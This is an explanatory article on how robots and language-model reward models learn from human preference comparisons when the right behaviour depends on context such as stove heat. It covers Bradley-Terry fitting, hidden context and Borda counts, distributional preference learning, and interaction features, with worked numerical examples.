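# Learning rewards from human preferences when the right behaviour depends on context

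## How does a robot learn a reward from human preferences, and what counts as context?

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine infers its goal from people's judgements instead of following one that an engineer wrote by hand. This is harder when the right behaviour depends on context. Suppose a robot arm has to reach past a stove to a kitchen counter. While the stove is off, the arm may pass straight over it. Once the stove begins to heat, the arm should keep some distance, because the heat can damage its gripper, and it should stay much further away when the stove is on high. The task and the person stay the same throughout. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), a robotics paper from MIT, uses this example to argue that a robot should learn how circumstances change the importance of a consideration separately from how much the person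 cares about safety or speed.

Stating the difficulty exactly takes a little vocabulary. A state is a description of the scene at one moment: the angles of the arm's joints, the positions of the cup and the laptop, the heat of the stove. A reward function is a rule that gives each state a score, and the robot then acts so as to make the score high. A feature is a measurable aspect of a state that may matter to a person, such as the arm's distance from the stove, and its weight is the number that says how much it counts against the other features. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum,

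$$R(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s),$$

where $\phi_i(s)$ is the value of feature $i$ in state $s$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, and the example below does the same.

### From comparisons to weights

Few people could say what number the distance to a stove deserves, but most can look at two pictures of the arm and pick the better one. A question of this kind is a paired comparison. The usual way to turn the answers into weights is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

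$$P(s_B \succ s_A) = \frac{e^{R(s_B)}}{e^{R(s_A)} + e^{R(s_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(s_B) - R(s_A))}}.$$

For example, the arm might be above the burner in $s_A$, on the direct line to the counter, and well off to one side in $s_B$. The reward depends on two features, distance from the stove and directness of the path, with values of 0.1 and 0.9 in $s_A$ and 0.8 and 0.4 in $s_B$. With a weight of 2 on distance and 1 on directness, $R(s_A) = 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1$ and $R(s_B) = 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0$. The difference is 0.9, so the model predicts that the person will choose $s_B$ about 71% of the time. Doubling both weights would raise this to 86% without changing the ranking. The ratio of the weights therefore represents what the person prefers, while their overall size represents how consistently the person chooses.

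Fitting runs this calculation backwards, from the person's answers to the weights. The learner starts with a guess at the weights, computes the probability that the guess gives to each of the person's answers, and adjusts the weights to make those answers as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood estimation. As Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the model is the binary logit that economists use for choices between two alternatives. In practice the learner minimises a loss, the sum of $-\log P$ over the chosen options. In the example, the loss is 0.34 if the person picks $s_B$ and 1.24 if they pick $s_A$, which moves the weights further. The weights move in the direction of the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected options, scaled by one minus the probability that the model had given to the choice. When the person picks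 $s_B$, this gives 0.29 times (0.7, −0.5), so a step of size one adds 0.20 to the weight on distance and subtracts 0.14 from the weight on directness.

The robot needs varied comparisons, because repeating the pair above fixes only the quantity $0.7w_1 - 0.5w_2$, and infinitely many choices of weights give the same value. Even varied comparisons can't fix the absolute level of the reward, since adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. In a small example from Rawat, an owner can keep or replace an engine at low or high mileage. The reward recovered from the owner's preferences is too low by 0.76 at low mileage and too high by 0.10 at high mileage, yet every predicted preference is correct. Similarly, if each question compares two positions of the arm beside a stove at the same heat, the robot can learn which position is better at that heat, but not whether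 a hot kitchen is worse overall than a cold one. This doesn't matter if the robot can choose only where to put its arm.

A robot can learn a reward from demonstrations and corrections as well as comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task, and the learner looks for a reward function under which that behaviour scores well. In learning from corrections, somebody might push the arm away from the stove in mid-movement, and the robot changes its weights to agree with the push.

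### From two papers in 2017 to current practice

Much current practice goes back to two papers from 2017. In one of them, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of trajectories, or whole stretches of behaviour, in simulated driving. Their system chose each question so that the answer would rule out the largest share of the remaining candidate reward functions. One reason for this approach was that the learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories that come up during training. This matters for context because a robot trained only around cold stoves has no answers from people about hot ones.

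*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-made features with a neural network that computes the reward from what the agent observes and does. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks one. The method adds up the predicted reward over each clip and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals to predict which clip the person will pick, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Three processes run side by side: the agent practises against the current reward, people compare clips of its behaviour, and the network refits itself to all the comparisons so far. Each run on the simulated robot tasks used 700 human answers, which took three to five seconds each. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions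 with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues allow for answers that don't fit the formula. If a person judges two clips equally good, the answer counts half for each, and if the person cannot compare them, the pair is left out of the data. They also assume that one answer in ten is random, because people still make mistakes however large the difference between the clips. This assumption limits any predicted probability to at most 95%.

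In work on language models, a learned reward of this kind, usually a neural network, is called a reward model, and it is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in three parts: developers collect preferences between answers, train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against that reward, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Rawat calls RLHF the predominant method for aligning large language models, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as only one component of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the same subject, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on paired rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss.

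The developers' documents support part of this. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for post-training. This is good evidence that large developers still collect preferences, but weaker evidence that they use reward models, because a developer can instead use direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

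Robotics researchers still use paired comparisons on a large scale, though often without a person to judge them. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose reward model for robot arms on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Their software generates most of the comparisons. For example, it pairs a successful attempt with a failed one, or plays part of a good attempt backwards and labels the result as worse.

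### Four meanings of context

The word "context" has at least four uses in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Context may mean a condition of the world. Stove heat is the running example, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues test several more: how full a cup is when the robot carries it past a laptop, how heavy a block is, and how sharp a utensil is when a person is nearby. Such conditions change which behaviour is right, but the person isn't asked to choose between them. What follows is mainly about context in this sense.

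"Context" can also mean the task. Robometer takes a written instruction along with the video. In part of its training, it is shown videos of two different tasks and the instruction for one of them, and the video that matches the instruction is labelled as better. The same movement then earns a reward under one instruction and none under the other. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues object that traditional methods treat a change in the world as a change of task, so a robot must learn a new reward from scratch when its stove becomes hot. In work on language models, "context" commonly means the prompt, which can contain both the request and the facts relevant to it.

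The person judging is also part of the context. In a study with twelve participants, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let each one teach a robot how the distance to a stove should matter at different levels of heat. Seven had broadly the same idea, and five had their own variants. For the distance between a utensil and a human, the split was six and six. These proportions are weak evidence, because the sample was small and the researchers grouped the answers only afterwards. But the heat of the stove does not determine the right distance for everyone. Rawat argues that when a developer pools many people's answers, the fitted score is a compromise that depends on who answered which questions and on the loss function, rather than a neutral "human preference".

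Last, people use "context" for anything that affected a judgement but is missing from the data, which is called hidden context. Lambert's examples include the interface in which the comparison appeared, how its framing influenced the answer, and whether the judge was a paid worker or a volunteer. Whether something is hidden context depends on what the data records, so this use can overlap with all the others. For example, stove heat is hidden context if the person could see the glowing ring but the robot has no way to detect it.

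### When a reward is static

Write $x$ for what the robot can choose, such as the position of its arm, and $c$ for the condition of the world, such as the heat of the stove. A full state is then the pair $(x, c)$. A reward is static if its ranking of the available behaviours is the same in every context, that is, if for any two options $x$ and $x'$ and any two contexts $c$ and $c'$ in which both are available,

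$$R(x, c) \ge R(x', c) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad R(x', c') \le R(x, c').$$

The linear reward in the earlier example is static because both its features describe only where the arm is. Whether $s_B$ has a higher reward than $s_A$ depends on the sign of $0.7w_1 - 0.5w_2$, which doesn't include the stove's temperature. So no choice of weights can rank $s_A$ higher when the stove is cold and $s_B$ higher when it is hot.

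Adding the stove's heat to the reward helps only if heat can change which position scores higher. Let $h$ be the heat of the stove, from 0 to 1. Adding a third term $w_3 h$ to the sum changes both positions' scores by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same and the reward is still static. Suppose the reward is instead $2h \times \text{distance} + \text{directness}$. When the stove is cold, $s_A$ scores 0.9 and $s_B$ scores 0.4. At full heat, $s_A$ scores 1.1 and $s_B$ scores 2.0. The ranking reverses at a heat of about 0.36. This reward is a fixed function with constant weights, but it is not static because its ranking of the positions depends on the heat.

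The definition concerns only how options are ranked. A static reward can therefore predict more consistent choices in one context than in another, as long as the same option stays ahead. For example, it might predict that people choose the better option 60% of the time when the stove is cool and 95% of the time when it is hot. A robot with a static reward can also behave differently from one day to the next. If a tall pan blocks the path over the burner, the arm will go around, but only because the path over the burner is no longer available.

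A single learned reward function can therefore, in principle, account for context. The network of Christiano and colleagues computes reward from the agent's observations, so it could learn to respond to a glowing burner if the burner were visible and people's comparisons depended on it. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also start from a reward that takes both the features and the whole state as inputs, $R_\theta(\phi(s), s)$. In their simulations, the state is a list of 23 numbers that includes the stove's heat. Their proposed method, calibrated features, uses context more narrowly, to transform each feature before the weights are applied.

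## What does a single reward learn when the context is left out of the data?

Suppose a robot's designers ask people to compare paths past a stove but don't record whether the stove is on. The people can see whether the burner is glowing and answer accordingly, so the stove's state is hidden context. The reward the robot learns then depends on how often the stove was on.

### A shortcut, a detour and an unrecorded stove

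A stripped-down version of the stove example makes the effect easy to calculate. Let $e$ stand for speed, $d$ for distance from the stove and $h$ for heat, which is 0 when the stove is cold and 1 when it is hot. The person's true utility, meaning the score they would give a path if they could put a number on it, is

$$u = e + 3hd.$$

The robot can take a shortcut over the burner ($e=1$, $d=0$) or a detour around it ($e=0$, $d=1$). The shortcut is worth 1 at any heat. The detour is worth 0 when the stove is cold and 3 when it is hot.

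If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the shortcut wins 73% of comparisons beside a cold stove, and the detour wins 88% beside a hot one. A learner that knew the heat could get both cases right. Without it, the learner has only the pooled answers. If the stove was hot in a share $q$ of the comparisons, then

$$P(\text{detour wins}) = 0.27(1-q) + 0.88q.$$

When the stove is hot 20% of the time, the detour wins 39% of all comparisons. The fitted reward scores it 0.44 below the shortcut, so the robot moves its arm over the stove even when it is hot. When the stove is hot half the time, the detour wins about 57% of comparisons and scores 0.30 above the shortcut, so the robot goes around the stove even when it is cold. These results already assume unlimited data, so collecting more answers wouldn't help. No other pair of scores would be right for both hot and cold stoves, because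 a static reward allows only one ranking.

The designers could not tell from the fit that context was missing. Bradley-Terry predicts a 57% win rate for two paths that differ by 0.30 in score, so the model matches the pooled data perfectly. The learned reward also depends on how often the stove was hot during data collection, so a robot taught in a workshop where the stove was mostly off will keep taking the shortcut in a restaurant kitchen where it is mostly on.

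The learned reward often picks the path that is better on average, but not always. The detour has an average utility of $3q$ and the shortcut has 1, so the detour is better on average when the stove is hot more than 33% of the time. The fitted reward favours the detour only when the detour wins more than half the comparisons, which happens when the stove is hot more than about 38% of the time.

| Share of comparisons with a hot stove | Detour wins | Learned reward picks | Better on average | Average utility of the learned choice | Average utility if the robot knew the heat |
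|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | shortcut | shortcut | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 35% | 48% | shortcut | detour | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 57% | detour | detour | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The gap between 33% and 38% arises because the logistic function flattens as the difference in utility grows, so strong preferences count for less than they should. The better path is ahead by 2 points of utility when the stove is hot and by 1 when it is cold, so one hot occasion should count for as much as two cold ones. But its win rates in the two cases are 38 and 23 percentage points above one half, a ratio of about 1.65 instead of 2.

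In the 35% row, this lowers the average reward by only 0.05, from the detour's 1.05 to 1.00. Not knowing whether the stove is hot lowers it far more, since even the best single choice averages 0.65 less than choosing with that knowledge. The first loss can become the larger one when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that a hot burner would destroy the gripper, and the weight on distance rises from 3 to 10. The detour is now better on average once the stove is hot more than 10% of the time, but the fitted reward doesn't switch to it until about 32%. Raising the weight further hardly changes this figure, because the detour already wins nearly every comparison beside a hot stove.

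Human error helps here. If people always picked the path with the higher utility, their answers would show only which path was better, and the fitted reward would switch at 50%. If people made many more errors than in the example, the switch would move towards 33%, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around its middle.

### Why the answer is a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons with hidden context ranks options by their Borda count. The hidden context can be a fact about the world that the person sees and the learner doesn't, the person's identity, the criterion they were using, or a momentary lapse.

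The name comes from a voting rule associated with Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter places below them. In preference learning, the equivalent is an option's average win rate:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b).$$

Here $A$ is the set of options, and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ beats $b$ when the hidden context varies as it did in the data. We set $p(a,a) = 1/2$. The hot and cold occasions can be treated as two blocs of voters, where $q$ is the size of the hot bloc.

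The proof is short. Fitting raises an option's score when it wins more often than the model predicted and lowers it when it wins less often. At the best fit these pushes cancel, so each option's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{c \in A} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \mathrm{BC}(a),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r$ is the fitted reward. Now hold all the fitted scores fixed and consider the function $f(t) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$. It rises steadily with $t$, and the equation above says that $f(r(a)) = \mathrm{BC}(a)$ for every option. A higher Borda count therefore always goes with a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the proof in this form and trace the central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues'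 contribution was to apply the result to hidden context.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward function that can give each option any score. It also assumes that a best fit exists, which fails if one option never loses, because its score would grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

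With two options, the Borda count favours the one that wins more often, but adding a third option can reverse their order. Suppose the stove is hot 40% of the time, so the detour wins 51% of its comparisons with the shortcut. Now add a path on which the arm creeps slowly over the burner ($e=0$, $d=0$), which is worth 0 at any heat. The shortcut beats this slow path 73% of the time, but the detour beats it only 68% of the time, because the detour and the slow path are equally good when the stove is cold. The Borda counts are now 0.572 for the shortcut and 0.565 for the detour, so the learned reward puts the shortcut first and the robot's choice changes. Yet the detour still wins the direct comparison and has the higher average utility, 1.2 against 1.

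Siththaranjan and colleagues give a starker case, in which an option with an average utility of 6 ranks below one with an average of 2.8, despite winning 60% of direct comparisons between the two. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that the result of direct preference optimisation also depends on which alternatives people compare. To see how often this matters, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and used the answers to estimate how much different groups of respondents valued each option. With the groups' preferences held fixed, changing how often each option came up for comparison changed the Borda ranking in 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option in 136.

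### When pooling is harmless, and when no method can repair it

If one path is better than another at every heat, it has the higher Borda count, and the pooled reward ranks the two correctly even though the heat is missing from the data. So under the theorem's assumptions, leaving out the heat causes errors only for pairs whose ranking heat would reverse. Halpern and colleagues describe an exception. When the reward has to be a weighted sum of given features, as it often is in robotics, the fitted reward can rank one option higher even though every person prefers the other. The same few weights have to account for all the comparisons at once, so weights that fit the other comparisons well can misrank a pair on which everybody agrees.

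Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the pooled reward ranks options by average utility if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each option's utility, and small differences in utility still affect which option wins. A person's random mistakes may roughly meet these conditions, but stove heat does not, because it changes the value of the detour by 3 and leaves the value of the shortcut unchanged.

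Where the condition fails, a better way of fitting the reward may not help, because the comparisons may not contain enough information to rank the options correctly. In one example, the first option is always worth 0 and the second option's value depends on a hidden coin toss. The second option is worth 3 or −1 in one world, and 1 or −3 in another. If people choose without error, they pick it half the time in both worlds, though its average value is +1 in the first world and −1 in the second. Any method that receives only the comparisons must give the same ranking in both worlds, so it gets one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to people who choose with error, under any continuous model of how they choose.

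Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much utility can be lost this way in the worst case when users disagree. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how consistently each person chooses. They measure the loss as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the option the method picks. For Borda count, this ratio can reach roughly $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proved that it never exceeds $\beta(1+e^{-\beta})/(1-e^{-\beta})$, which is about 5.1 when $\beta$ is 5, so the worst case is now known almost exactly. Gölz and colleagues also showed that no method can guarantee a ratio lower than about $\beta/2$ if each person answers one question. The ratio may be much lower on ordinary data. In the kitchen where the burner would destroy the gripper,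 it is 3 when the stove is hot 30% of the time.

Average utility may not always be the right standard. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a college-admissions chatbot, most users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. Borda count gives the minority's need too little weight, but the same discounting of extreme utilities would limit the influence of a small group with extreme and dangerous preferences. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, at the risk of blandness. This defence is much weaker when the hidden context is whether a stove is hot. People who disagree may have to live with a compromise, but a single person doesn't need one here, because the robot could behave differently around a hot stove and a cold one.

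### Predicting a spread instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible utilities for each option instead of a single score. In one version, a network outputs a mean $m_a$ and a standard deviation $s_a$ for each option $a$, which describe a bell curve. To compare $a$ with $b$, the model divides the gap between the means by the combined spread:

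$$z = \frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}.$$

One version of the network predicts that people will prefer $a$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the loss for each such answer is $-\log \Phi(z)$. It can therefore fit a near-even split with either similar means or a wide spread. The other version is categorical. It spreads probability over a fixed list of utility values, ten in the experiments, so it can represent an option that is either very good or very bad.

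Comparing the detour with several other paths reveals the spread. Suppose that the stove is hot half the time and people choose without error. The detour then beats both a fast path over the burner, worth 1, and a slower one, worth 0.5, half the time. If each path had a single score, the detour should win less often against the fast path than against the slower one. A wide spread explains the equal win rates, because the detour beats both paths when the stove is hot and loses to both when it is cold. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this spread remains however much data the learner has.

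To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[m_a]}{\mathrm{Var}[m_a] + \mathbb{E}[s_a^2]},$$

the share of the variation in utility that the recorded features explain. A low value suggests that something outside the data is affecting the answers.

The first test of the method used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The average utility rises smoothly, but the Borda count drops from about 0.9 just below 0.8 to 0.45 at 0.8. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, while the distributional version correctly predicted a wide spread of utility for options above 0.8.

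Their main experiment used a public Anthropic dataset of conversations, each with two possible final replies. People had judged some pairs by which reply was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both sets isn't given the criterion for each pair. But most of the harmlessness examples began with a request for something harmful, so the models could still infer the criterion from the request. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

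When the criterion was properly hidden, $r^2$ fell. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop in both versions is good evidence that the method can detect a strong conflict, though the researchers had built the conflict into the data. But the same helpfulness labels scored 0.89 in one version and 0.63 in the other, so a designer could not rely on a fixed threshold to detect missing context.

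The researchers also tested the reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful reply, and they counted how often a model scored the harmful one higher. A cautious variant ranked replies by the bottom 1% of the range of predicted scores instead of the mean, which penalises replies whose predicted scores vary widely.

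| Reward model | Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
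| Categorical, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from ranking replies cautiously. When replies are ranked by mean reward, both distributional models score the harmful reply higher more often than the ordinary model trained on the same mixture does. With cautious ranking, the categorical model does so roughly half as often as the ordinary model, but its accuracy is two points lower.

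The same caution could lead to the wrong choice in the kitchen. Under $u = e + 3hd$, the shortcut is always worth 1 and the detour is sometimes worth 0, so a robot that guards against the worst case takes the shortcut even when the stove is hot. If the utility is instead written as a penalty for being near the heat, $u = e - 3h(1-d)$, the shortcut is worth 1 or −2 and the detour is always worth 0, so the same robot takes the detour. At each heat level, the difference in utility between the two paths is the same under both formulas. People would therefore answer every comparison the same way under either one, and their answers cannot show which path carries the risk.

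### What a spread leaves unexplained

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address a related gap in the mean-and-variance version. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number, or adding a constant to every mean, changes none of the predicted choices. They proved that two extra labels for each option are enough to determine both quantities. One label records whether the option clears a low bar of quality, and the other whether it clears a high one. In the kitchen example, these labels would show that the shortcut is sometimes unacceptable, which comparisons alone could not. Their method improved reward models on four datasets in which people disagree, but the extra labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the experiments don't show how well people would supply them.

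Natural disagreement is harder to detect than a conflict planted by researchers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of replies, and found that their preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. When they trained the mean-and-variance method of Siththaranjan and colleagues on these judgements, it predicted people's choices correctly only 53% and 57% of the time, against 66% and 68% for ordinary Bradley-Terry models. It was somewhat better than the Bradley-Terry models at identifying the divisive pairs, scoring 0.55 and 0.57 against their 0.46 and 0.48, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

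Zhang and colleagues then changed the training to use ties and preference strength, and to account for people's tendency to judge similar replies alike. Accuracy recovered fully, and detection rose to 0.62 and 0.58. A categorical model reached 0.65 on the one dataset where they could train it, but even that score would make it a weak detector of missing context.

A bell curve also poorly describes the value of a detour that is worth either 0 or 3, because it puts the most probability around values that never occur. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model whose predicted distributions can have several peaks. The extra peaks appeared more often on examples where people disagreed strongly or split into camps. Two peaks would suggest that some unrecorded condition has two settings, but they would not identify the condition.

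Often the data cannot even show that there is a hidden condition. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that an even split in anonymous answers is compatible with people choosing at random, with two firm and opposed camps, or with people who would have declined to choose if the form had let them. The first case calls for averaging out the noise, the second for treating the groups differently, and the third for asking another question. Offering a "neither" option reveals how many people were forced to choose, and asking the same person the same question twice separates stable disagreement from noise.

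The second of these checks also works for the stove. If the stove is hot half the time, two answers collected on different occasions disagree 49% of the time. If the designers ask the question twice while the heat stays the same, the answers disagree only 30% of the time. If nothing were hidden and people were merely inconsistent, both figures would be 49%. The gap shows that something stays constant within an occasion and changes between occasions. The gap would be just as large if this were the person's mood or whether a child was in the room, so someone has to work out that it is the heat before the designers can record it and give it to the reward as an input.

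## Is it enough to give the reward the context as an input?

Whether it is enough to give the reward the stove's heat as an input depends on how the reward uses the heat and on which kitchens the robot learned in.

### Why heat has to multiply distance

A separate heat term, $w_3h$, can't change the ranking of two paths past the same stove, because the heat is the same for both and the term cancels when a person compares them. For the same reason, the person's answers don't help the learner estimate $w_3$, which stays at its initial value.

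If we replace this term with the product of heat and distance, which statisticians call an interaction, the reward becomes $w_1e + w_2d + w_3hd$. The detour's reward then exceeds the shortcut's by $w_2 - w_1 + w_3h$. With $w_1=1$, $w_2=0$ and $w_3=3$, this difference is $-1$ when the stove is cold and $2$ when it is hot, as the earlier example requires. The learner fits the weights as before.

Many robots add up the reward over every moment of a movement. A plain heat term then adds a fixed amount per second, so paths that take longer collect more of it and the term no longer cancels. If the detour takes four seconds and the shortcut takes two, a positive $w_3$ can put the detour ahead when the stove is hot, which looks like the right behaviour. But a path that moves slowly over the burner for four seconds gets the same bonus. This reward favours slow movement in a hot kitchen, wherever the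 arm is.

Turney's *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* gives a formal definition that fits the role of heat here. When a program predicts a class from several features, a feature is primary if its value alone changes the probability of some class, and contextual if it changes the probabilities only in combination with other features. In recognising spoken vowels, for example, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant. In a numerical example with two equally likely classes, knowing only the contextual feature leaves them equally likely. If the primary feature equals 1, the probability of the second class falls to 44%, but if the contextual feature also equals 1, it rises to 53% and the best guess changes from the first class to the second.

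In a paired comparison, the class is the option that the person picks. If the software shows the two paths in random order, the chance of picking the first one given heat alone is 50%, but heat and distance together make the choice fairly predictable. A designer who tested the recorded variables one at a time would therefore discard heat. Distance can fail the same test, because if the stove is hot in about 38% of comparisons, the person picks the shortcut half the time and distance alone doesn't help predict the choice. Whether a feature counts as primary or contextual depends on the data as well as on the feature.

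Searching for useful combinations also takes more work than testing single features. Turney points out that a program can't in general check every subset, and that in a limited sample, chance will probably make every feature look slightly informative. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' simulated scenes have 23 state variables and three features, so pairing one variable with one feature already gives 69 possible products, though only two of the variables act as context.

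### What a flexible reward can represent, and what the data determine

If the reward is a neural network, nobody has to write down the product of heat and distance. When heat $h$ and distance $d$ are each either 0 or 1, one hidden unit can compute the product as $\max(0, h+d-1)$, which is 1 when the stove is hot and the arm is far away, and 0 in the other three cases. A larger network can approximate more complicated relationships, so a single reward that takes the whole state as input can work in principle.

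The same hidden unit shows how giving the reward the context as an input can fail in practice. When heat and distance are both one half, their product is 0.25 but the unit gives 0. If people have only compared paths at the two extremes of heat, their answers fit both functions equally well and don't determine what the robot should do near a lukewarm stove.

The answers determine even less if the context never varied. Suppose every comparison took place beside a hot stove, and people also judged the slow path that passes over the burner, which fixes the weight on speed at 1. The answers then determine that $w_2 + w_3 = 3$, but not the value of either weight.

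| Weight on distance | Weight on heat × distance | Detour's lead, hot stove | Detour's lead, cold stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All three rewards fit the data perfectly, but only the first is right about a cold stove. Learners often add a small penalty on the squares of the weights. Here the penalty favours the even split in the middle row, so the robot wastes time going around a cold stove. The opposite case, where every comparison took place beside a cold stove, is dangerous. The product was always zero in those comparisons, so the penalty keeps the product's weight at zero and the robot passes over the burner when it is hot.

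If the stove is hot only occasionally, the learner can still find the interaction but needs more answers. With 100 comparisons between the shortcut and the detour, half of them beside a hot stove, the standard error of $w_3$ is about 0.54. If only ten of the 100 are beside a hot stove, it is about 1.0, and the designers would need around 345 comparisons to bring it back to 0.54.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had this kind of coverage problem in their simulations. They drew states at random from a continuous range, and some of the learned representations failed to capture that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off. They didn't see this failure in their user study, where heat had only a few possible levels.

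### Why dropping unreliable features does not help

Trying to avoid the problem by using only features that matter in every context can go wrong, as a driving example in *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) shows. A self-driving car should usually ignore the speed of the car in the next lane, or it may follow that car through a red light or slow down when that car is turning left. At a pedestrian crossing, however, the other car may be braking for somebody the self-driving car can't see, so a model that never uses its speed may hit the pedestrian. In the kitchen, distance matters only when the stove is hot, so a reward restricted to features that always matter would contain only speed, and the robot would take the shortcut even when the stove is hot.

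Their alternative has two stages. For a small part of the training data, someone marks which features a good decision should depend on, and a first model learns to predict these marks. The software then blanks out or scrambles the features that this model predicts are irrelevant, and a second model makes the decision from the altered input.

In one test, a program learned by imitating an expert in MountainCar, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Knowing the previous action is normally harmful because the imitator relies on it too much. But the researchers added noise to the car's velocity in part of the simulation, and there the previous action helps to show which way the car is heading. The imitator scored −170.4 without the previous action and −194 when it always had it (closer to zero is better). The two-stage method, which used the previous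 action only where it helped, scored −139.5 with marks on 10% of the training data.

The gain was smaller in the other tests. In one, a program had to distinguish waterbirds from land birds in photographs. The background is an unreliable clue when the bird is clear but a useful one when the bird is blurred or cropped, as it was in about 5% of the images. On the group of images where each method did worst, ordinary training was right 67% of the time and the two-stage method 72.8%. A rival method reached 73%, but it needed the true context of every training image, while the two-stage method needed marks on only 10% of them. On real driving data from Waymo, the two-stage method cut the error in predicting the self-driving car's path by about 5%, from 0.817 to 0.774. For that test, annotators had marked which other road users mattered, and nobody had to list the contexts.

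Ghosal and colleagues also explain why it can be hard for a flexible model to discover contexts by itself. The model has to tell contexts apart to learn when to use a feature. But if nobody has marked the contexts, the only sign of a change is that different features become useful, and the model can't detect this until it has learned to use those features. Marking the contexts solves this because the first stage can learn from the marks directly.

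All three tests concern classification, imitation or prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about rewards learned from preferences. The method also treats each feature as either relevant or irrelevant. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues object to this binary treatment because a feature's importance often changes gradually. For example, distance from a stove should matter somewhat when the stove is warm.

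### A separate reward for each context, or a rule that sets the weights

Designers can also learn one static reward per context and switch between them. Some early work on mixed demonstrations did this by sorting the demonstrations into groups and fitting a reward to each. But each reward is then fitted only to its own group's data. In the kitchen, the robot would have to learn how much speed matters twice, although the answer is the same at both heats, and it would have no reward for a half-hot stove. Ten conditions that can each be on or off would require up to 1,024 rewards.

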